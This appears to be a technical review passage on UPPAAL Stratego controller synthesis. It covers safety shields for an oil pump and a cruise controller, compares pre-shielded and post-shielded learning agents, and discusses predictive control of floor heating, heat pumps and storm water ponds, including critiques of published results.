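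In Simulink, the average volume was 13.45 litres with the simple controller, 11.16 with HYDAC's smart controller, and 7.44 with the best of the new ones. The controller with 14 schedules averaged 7.64. Simulations of the smart controller over ten cycles showed no violation. Random variations partly cancel out over time, while PHAVer's analysis also covers cases where consumption is always too high or always too low.

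In *A "Hybrid" Approach for Synthesizing Optimal Controllers of Hybrid Systems* (2012), Zhao, Zhan and colleagues replaced the rounded game with formulas that describe all safe switching times. They solved the formulas partly by exact algebra and partly by numerical search, and improved on the 2009 results by up to 7.5%. *Optimal and Robust Controller Synthesis*, a 2018 paper on energy timed automata, used the same pump as a case study.

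### The pump's sampled shield

Brorholt and colleagues needed no starting range or separate schedules. The time within the cycle is part of the state, so the safety game covers unlimited operation directly. The shield can also respond to the volume throughout the cycle, while the 2009 controller measures it only at the start.

The two-second wait affects much of this shield. If the pump is on and the accumulator is nearly full, the controller can wait until the last moment to turn the pump off. But once the pump is off, no new oil arrives for two seconds. Ten seconds into the cycle, the machine could use 5.2 litres in that time, so turning the pump off is safe only if the accumulator contains at least 10.1 litres. With less oil, the shield keeps the pump running, even if the agent's objective favours a lower volume.

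The sampled shield has no proof, and it may also tolerate fewer kinds of error. For the pump, Brorholt and colleagues mention uncertainty only in the machine's consumption. With cells of width 0.1, a sensor error of 0.06 litres can make the controller look up the neighbouring cell, where the shield may allow a different action. PHAVer's proof covered such errors. Performance is harder to compare, because Brorholt and colleagues compare their pump controllers with each other and not with those from 2009 or 2012.

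The pump's shield took the longest to compute:

| System | Cell width | Cells | Supporting points per dimension | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 1 | 190,000 | 2 | 1 min 50 s | initial state unsafe |
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 1.5 million | up to 4 | 13 to 36 min | shield |
| Converter | 0.02 | 1.7 million | 2 to 4 | 4 to 18 min | shield |
| Converter | 0.01 | 7.0 million | 2 to 4 | 16 to 79 min | shield |
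| Oil pump | 0.2 | 280,000 | 2 | 3 min 7 s | initial state unsafe |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | 2 | 32 min | shield |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | 3 | 1 h 37 min | shield |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | 4 | 5 h 23 min | shield |

Using four supporting points per dimension instead of two made the computation ten times as long for the pump, which has more variables than the other systems. All the shields in the table passed the million-run test described earlier, including the pump's shield with two points per dimension, so the extra five hours brought no improvement that this test could detect.

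### Penalties, post-shields and pre-shields

Brorholt and colleagues used these three systems, as well as the bouncing ball and the random walk, to compare agents with no shield, agents with a post-shield and agents with a pre-shield. During training, the agents without a pre-shield received a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each safety violation, which did not count towards the final cost. They repeated each training ten times, evaluated every trained agent on 1,000 runs, and averaged the results.

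When penalties for safety violations were low, the agents without a shield had the lowest costs but broke the safety limits. Higher penalties made violations rarer but did not eliminate them. No shielded agent broke the limits, and pre-shielded agents generally had lower costs than post-shielded ones.

In cruise control, the agent with the post-shield had a cost of 11,371, while the one with the pre-shield had a cost of 6,912, or 39% less, because the two had learned different behaviour. An agent that trains without a shield might learn to follow at 15 metres when both cars are driving at 10 m/s. Under the braking formula, Ego isn't allowed to hold its speed at that distance, so the post-shield makes it brake. Ego falls back, the agent accelerates to return to 15 metres, and the shield intervenes again. An agent that trains under the shield can't stay at 15 metres, so it learns to settle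 at a distance where it can hold its speed.

In this comparison, the agent with the post-shield had trained with a penalty of only 10, against costs in the thousands, so its training did little to discourage it from entering the states in which the shield later intervened. A larger penalty could reduce the number of interventions, but the agent would still be learning to avoid accidents in general rather than to work within this particular shield.

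### Choosing the replacement action

When a post-shield blocks an action, it may have several safe ones to choose from. For example, if accelerating is unsafe, Ego may be able to hold its speed or brake. Only cruise control offers this choice, because the other systems have two actions each and blocking one leaves only the other.

Brorholt and colleagues started with a post-shield that picks a safe replacement at random, and compared it with three alternatives. For two of them, Stratego used 4,000 further runs to learn which replacements lead to the fewest interventions or the lowest cost. The third takes the safe action that the agent rates highest.

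| Replacement action | Cost | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Learned, for fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| Learned, for lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| Preferred by the agent | 11,493 | 14.6 |
| None needed (pre-shield) | 6,912 | – |

The best replacement rule lowered the cost by only 5% and required 29% more interventions. This is probably because Ego has to stay close to Front to keep the cost low, and the agent chooses unsafe actions more often there. Braking harder leads to fewer interventions but a larger gap.

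Following the agent's own preference was slightly worse than choosing at random, but the 1% difference could be due to chance. The agent's ratings assume it can act freely afterwards, which is no longer true under the shield. None of the three rules changes the agent's behaviour between interventions, so none can correct a policy that keeps steering towards states where the shield must intervene.

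### Results on physical systems

All these results for sampled shields come from simulating the models that Brorholt and colleagues used to build the shields, so the results cannot reveal errors in those models.

The 2009 pump study went further, using Simulink models that HYDAC had supplied for its own controllers. *Mode-Target Games*, a 2015 paper on controller synthesis, tested a different kind of cruise controller in CarSim, an industry-standard simulator of car dynamics. The car in front leaves the lane after 3 seconds, and 10 seconds later another cuts in 30 metres ahead and slows down. The controller met all its requirements, and the paper cites a separate publication for a hardware implementation. The controller was not a sampled shield, so its success doesn't show how well such a shield would work in a real car.

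## Floor heating and storm water ponds

Brorholt and colleagues computed the shields for the car, the converter and the pump once, before the controllers started running. Houses and storm water ponds change so slowly that a controller has minutes to compute between decisions. Researchers at Aalborg therefore let UPPAAL Stratego repeatedly learn a new strategy during operation, for the current state and the latest weather forecast. In simulations this mostly does better than the fixed rules in use today, but most of these studies give no guarantee that the system stays within safety limits.

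### Learning a new strategy at every step

The method repeats five steps:

1. Measure the state of the system.
2. Fetch a forecast of the weather, prices or traffic.
3. Put both into the model and learn a strategy with a low expected cost up to a horizon, such as the next 45 minutes.
4. Apply the strategy's first action until the next decision.
5. Return to step 1.

Engineers call this model predictive control. Each new measurement corrects the errors of the last prediction, which keeps them from accumulating.

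In 2016, Larsen, Mikučionis and colleagues, in *Online and Compositional Learning of Controllers with Application to Floor Heating*, tried it on a single room. The room's temperature T follows

T′ = A(Tₑ − T) + H,

where Tₑ is the outdoor temperature, A measures how fast heat leaks out, and H is the heater's power. With their values, a closed window and a room at the target of 21 °C, fifteen minutes of heating add about 0.4 degrees, and fifteen minutes without heating take away about 0.2. Learning a strategy for the next 75 minutes took 4 to 8 seconds.

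Discomfort was the squared difference from the target temperature, summed over three days. A single strategy learned in advance for the whole period scored between 518 and 10,228, depending on which of four older Stratego learning methods was used. When a new strategy was learned every 15 minutes with a short horizon, all four methods scored between 548 and 588, which is slightly worse than the best long-term strategy but avoids the risk of a very bad one.

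Computing a shield in advance for a whole house would be impractical. Dividing each of eleven room temperatures into only ten intervals gives 10¹¹ cells, and eleven valves that can each be open or closed give 2,048 actions. Running just one simulation for each pair of cell and action would take nearly eight years at the speed of the bouncing ball's simulator.

Weather is the other difficulty, because a shield for a pond has to keep it safe in every storm its model allows, at any time. The shield would therefore keep the water low even through weeks of sunshine. A controller with a forecast can let the water rise when no rain is forecast, but its safety then depends on the forecast.

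Repeated learning also removes the need to store a large strategy, as Larsen notes, though it may be too slow for systems such as the voltage converter.

### Eleven rooms and eleven valves

The house in the 2016 study has 11 rooms, each with its own loop of hot-water pipe and a valve that is either open or closed. Wireless sensors report the temperatures every 15 minutes. The existing "bang-bang" controller then opens the valve of every room below its target and closes the others.

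This rule ignores how the rooms affect each other. Heat passes through open doors, and pipes to distant rooms also warm the rooms they run under. If too many valves are open, water circulates only through the shortest loops, and the living room, which has the longest, stays cold. The model for room i is

Tᵢ′ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(Tⱼ − Tᵢ) + Bᵢ(Tₑ − Tᵢ) + Σⱼ Hⱼᵢvⱼ.

The first sum is the heat exchanged with other rooms, the middle term is the heat lost to the outside, and the last sum is the heat from the pipes, where vⱼ is 1 if valve j is open and 0 otherwise. The values of A depend on which of eight doors are open. The house has no door sensors, so the model opens and closes the doors at random. The values of H fall for the long loops when the open valves exceed the system's capacity.

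The controller has 2³³, or 8.6 billion, sequences of valve settings to choose from over a three-period horizon. Larsen and colleagues therefore divided the valves into a group of five and a group of six. Stratego first learns settings for one group while the bang-bang rule controls the other, and then learns settings for the second group with the first strategy in place. Each step has at most 2¹⁸ sequences, about 262,000. The combined strategy is not guaranteed to come close to the best joint one. The controller also divides the heating capacity between the two parts of the house in proportion to the discomfort in each.

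The table gives the simulated discomfort over three days, weighted by the importance of each room. "Capacity-aware" is a bang-bang rule that serves the rooms with the greatest discomfort first and stops at the capacity limit.

| Scenario | Bang-bang | Capacity-aware | Stratego, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming up, mild winter | 53,550 | 31,718 | 29,541 |
| Warming up, severe winter | 163,635 | 82,250 | 66,611 |
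| Holding temperature, mild winter | 9,654 | 9,430 | 9,025 |
| Holding temperature, severe winter | 82,849 | 37,099 | 34,585 |
| Holding temperature, spring | 4,493 | 4,419 | 2,819 |

Compared with the existing controller, Stratego reduced discomfort by 7% to 59%. The measure squares the temperature differences, so a reduction of 59% means the typical difference shrank by about 36%.

The capacity-aware rule, which uses no learning, achieved 84% to 95% of this improvement on its own in both warm-up scenarios and the severe winter. Looking ahead mattered most in spring, when afternoons were warmer than the target temperature. Stratego used the forecast to close the valves early, while both simple rules kept heating until the rooms were too warm.

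Dividing the valves was essential. When Stratego learned to control all eleven at once, it did worse than the capacity-aware rule in two scenarios, and in one of those it also did worse than plain bang-bang control. Trying all 2,048 settings for a single period gave slightly less discomfort than the divided version in three of the five scenarios, but took about 171 seconds per decision instead of 16.

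None of these controllers has a safety limit. Stratego minimises discomfort, and a poor strategy makes the house too warm or too cold without breaking any rule in the model.

Goorden, Jensen and colleagues later reported in *STOMPC* 40% better comfort on average and about 10% less energy use, with a Simulink model in place of the house. All the comfort figures above come from simulation, but Larsen and colleagues had also built a scale model of the house with hardware from Seluxit, a Danish home-automation company. Lux and Srba (2018), in *Optimal Controller Synthesis with Application to Floor Heating*, describe how to turn strategies into code that runs on such hardware.

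### Heat pumps and electricity prices

Looking ahead also helps a controller when electricity prices vary, because a heat pump can warm the floors while power is cheap. *End-to-End Heat-Pump Control Using UPPAAL Stratego* used Stratego to weigh heating cost against comfort. *A toolchain for domestic heat-pump control using Uppaal Stratego* (Hasrat, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) continued this work on an experimental family house. *Towards Model-Driven Heat Pump Control in a Multi-Story Building* (Hasrat, Andersen and colleagues) then moved to an inhabited building where six apartments share one pump and a 200-litre water tank.

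The model used by Hasrat and colleagues needs three temperatures per apartment: the indoor air, the floor, and the building's outer shell. Sensors measure only the air temperature, so the controller estimates the other two by simulation. The constants that describe how heat flows between the three are estimated from three weeks of sensor data. With constants estimated in March, the model's average error in one apartment exceeded 1 °C by mid-April, so they recommend re-estimating the constants every six weeks. A shield computed once from the March model would have become outdated just as quickly.

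Every 90 minutes, Stratego learns a strategy for the next 12 hours. The controller uses it every 15 minutes to choose one of ten power levels for the pump and one of three ways to mix hot and returning water. Learning a new strategy every 15 minutes took six times as much computation and brought only a marginal improvement.

The existing controller sets the water temperature according to the weather outside. For a simulated week in January 2023, the two compare as follows:

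| | Existing controller | Stratego |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 487.5 kWh | 335.5 kWh |
| Cost | 217.5 kroner | 124.0 kroner |
| Average price per kWh | 0.45 kroner | 0.37 kroner |

The cost fell by 43%, mostly because the pump used 31% less energy and partly because it ran at cheaper times. The apartments received 30% less heat, although Hasrat and colleagues describe comfort as unchanged. The apartments were probably cooler on average, or ended the week with less heat stored in the floors. The discomfort measure cannot show this because it counts a degree above the target and a degree below it as equally bad.

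Raising the error in the weather forecast from 1 °C to as much as 4 °C reduced the savings by at most one percentage point. The test did not show the effect of errors in the building model, because it used the same thermal equations for the building as for the controller.

Comfort is only a weighted term in the objective, so no minimum temperature applies. With almost all the weight on cost, Stratego saved over 90% but made discomfort about two and a half times as high. Hasrat and colleagues consider that setting unacceptable, but only choosing a different weight prevents it.

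One of them has since founded a company, CEDAR, which has installed an enhanced version in several homes. CEDAR projects savings of 2,000 to 5,000 kroner a year from equipment that costs about 3,200 kroner. Independent field tests of learning controllers in homes are still rare. In one, *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), researchers ran a learning controller and a conventional predictive one, neither of which used Stratego, for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana.

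### Holding water back without flooding

A storm water pond collects rain from roofs and roads and releases it slowly into a stream. The water carries pollutants, mostly bound to particles, and the longer it stands, the more of them settle. But holding water longer leaves less room for new rain. *Flood Risk Mitigation and Valve Control in Stormwater Systems* (2022) describes valve rules that stored each storm's water for a day or two, which raised the flood risk when storms came in quick succession.

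Most ponds have a fixed outlet. Goorden, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds*, gave a simulated pond near Aarhus a valve with three settings, which the controller can change once an hour. The water volume V changes by V′ = Q_in − Q_out. Rain first gathers on the roofs and streets as a layer of depth S, with S′ = rain − kS, and runs into the pond at a rate proportional to S. The controller's penalty grows at a rate of 1 − w/W, where w is the water level and W = 300 cm is the overflow level. The penalty therefore grows more slowly when the pond is fuller, until it overflows.

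The rain model is based on three days of records from September 2019, which contain five showers. Goorden and colleagues let the length of every dry and wet spell, and the intensity of every shower, vary at random by up to 10% either way. Within a shower the intensity is constant, so the model contains no short cloudbursts.

The formal task has two parts: compute a strategy under which the pond never overflows, then learn the optimal strategy within it. UPPAAL Tiga's exact method would not have worked directly for the first part, because a water level is not a clock. According to a footnote, Goorden and colleagues instead put the requirement into the learning query, so that a run reaches its goal only if it completes three days without an overflow. The rain is therefore random during learning and never chosen as the worst case. A run with an overflow misses the goal, which is stricter than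 incurring a penalty, but the evidence for safety is still a limited number of simulated runs.

| Initial level | Outlet | Expected overflow | Cost | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | fixed | 1.8 minutes | 2,026 | 159 cm |
| 100 cm | learned | none reported | 2,480 | 128 cm |
| 0 cm | fixed | none reported | 2,945 | 95 cm |
| 0 cm | learned | none reported | 2,409 | 133 cm |
| 150 cm | learned | no strategy found | – | – |

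The average levels follow from the cost formula. When the pond starts at 100 cm, the learned controller avoids the overflow by keeping the water lower, which raises the settling cost by 22%. When the pond starts empty, the controller has room to hold water back and lowers the cost by 18%.

In the last row, the learner found no safe strategy from 150 cm. Goorden and colleagues interpret this as proof that none exists, and suggest using such results as a flood warning. That use is sensible, but the learner may have missed a safe strategy. The successful cases don't prove safety either. The paper plots ten runs of the learned controller from 100 cm, and ten runs without an overflow are compatible with an overflow probability of up to 41%, at 99% confidence.

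Two details of the set-up also weaken the comparison. The pond's permit allows a discharge of 95 litres per second, the flow of the fixed outlet. The valve's highest setting releases one and a half times as much, so the learned controller may be safe partly because it exceeds the permitted discharge. The published measurements also do not fit the results. The five showers bring 5.4 mm of rain, or about 32 cubic metres over the stated catchment of 0.59 hectares. That would raise the level of the 5,572-square-metre pond by 6 mm, far too little to lift it from 100 to 300 cm. The simulation must have used other values or units, so its results illustrate the method but do not predict how this pond would behave.

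In a later paper on *optimal control strategies for stormwater detention ponds*, Goorden, Larsen and colleagues (2024) no longer enforce safety by forbidding overflow. They use Stratego to minimise the duration of overflow while maximising the time the water is held, and they compute strategies both in advance and repeatedly during operation. In *Controlling stormwater detention ponds under partial observability*, Kim, Goorden and colleagues base the controller's decisions on noisy measurements of the water level. Kim, Larsen and colleagues divide the control task into parts, as in the floor heating study.

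Ponds can also be controlled predictively without Stratego. In *Real-time Regulation of Detention Ponds via Feedback Control* (2024), a conventional predictive controller held water for nearly 14 hours on average over a simulated year, compared with about 6 hours for a pond with its valves fixed at a quarter open. The pond with fixed valves treated 12% more runoff, but for a shorter time.

### STOMPC

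Stratego does not rerun synthesis on its own, so researchers had been writing scripts for each new case study to update the model, start the tool and read the result. STOMPC is a free Python framework that automates this. It writes the measured state into a Stratego model, runs the learning query, extracts the first action, and passes it to a simulator or the physical system. When the control period ends, it collects the new state and starts again.

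The simulator can be a separate program made by specialists in the field. For the ponds, STOMPC connects Stratego to EPA-SWMM, an established simulator of urban drainage. Every 15 minutes, it learns a strategy for the next 48 hours. Running the controller on EPA-SWMM is a better test than running it on its own model, because the two programs describe the water differently, so the test can reveal some modelling errors.

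Goorden and colleagues credit the approach with a 22% improvement for ponds, citing the 2021 study. In that study, 22% is the increase in settling cost when the pond starts at 100 cm. The improvement was 18%, for a pond that starts empty.

Their third example runs the loop every second. Stratego replans the lights at four junctions on a street in Aalborg, simulated in the traffic program VISSIM, using the expected arrival times of nearby vehicles. At the junction that improved least, delays fell by 27% and queues by 42%. The goal is to reduce delay, and no safety limit constrains the learner.

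A 2026 study, *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control*, applies Stratego to the gates of a fjord on the Danish west coast. Its model reads past forecasts and wind speeds from files, so the researchers can test other periods without changing it. Stratego returns the learned strategy as a decision tree, which comes with a proof of safety only if a safe strategy restricted the learner.

### What lies beyond the horizon

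Even a perfect plan for the next few hours can end in a state from which an accident is unavoidable. Suppose a pond can hold 100 units of water and release at most 10 per hour. It now contains 95 units, and the valve is closed so that particles can settle. A storm will add 50 units between the fifth and sixth hours, raising the level by 40 even with the valve open.

A controller that decides every hour and looks two hours ahead first detects the storm at hour four. It opens the valve, but the level has fallen only to 85 by hour five, and the pond overflows. Each earlier decision to keep the valve closed was safe within its two-hour horizon. To prevent the overflow, the controller had to lower the level to 60 by hour five. That meant opening the valve at hour one, which required looking at least five hours ahead.

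The cost function makes this worse. It rewards high water and does not penalize a full pond at the end of the plan, so the lowest-cost plan tends to end with the pond as full as the forecast permits. The heat pump has a milder version of the problem, since a plan that ends in 12 hours gains nothing from heat left in the floors. Replanning every 90 minutes keeps the controller from acting on the last part of each plan, where the short horizon distorts decisions most, but in a pond the new plan can come too late.

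A longer planning horizon helps if it covers the time the system needs to recover. If the published depth, area and permitted outflow are right, the pond near Aarhus takes about 49 hours to empty from full, slightly longer than STOMPC's 48-hour horizon. But the later parts of a long plan depend on rain forecasts further ahead, which are less reliable.

Control engineers solve the problem by requiring each plan to end in a state from which some known policy can keep the system safe forever, whatever the weather. The controller then always has a safe option at the next decision, because it can finish the old plan and switch to that policy. The run-time shields with a backup policy rely on the same argument, and so did the 2009 oil pump controller, whose cycles each end in the range where the next can begin. The argument also requires the old plan to be safe for every disturbance the model allows,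 which a strategy learned from average results does not ensure.

The learning queries in the heating studies require only that the run reach the horizon, and the 2021 pond query adds only that no overflow has happened by then. Neither requires that the system can stay safe afterwards, a condition that a shield's safe cells could supply. A pond has only a few variables, so a grid is feasible, and Stratego could learn from the forecast while the shield kept the level low enough for the next storm. The shield would have to assume a limit on rainfall, since no pond is safe against unlimited rain. It would also reduce settling, because it would have to reserve space for storms that are not in the forecast.
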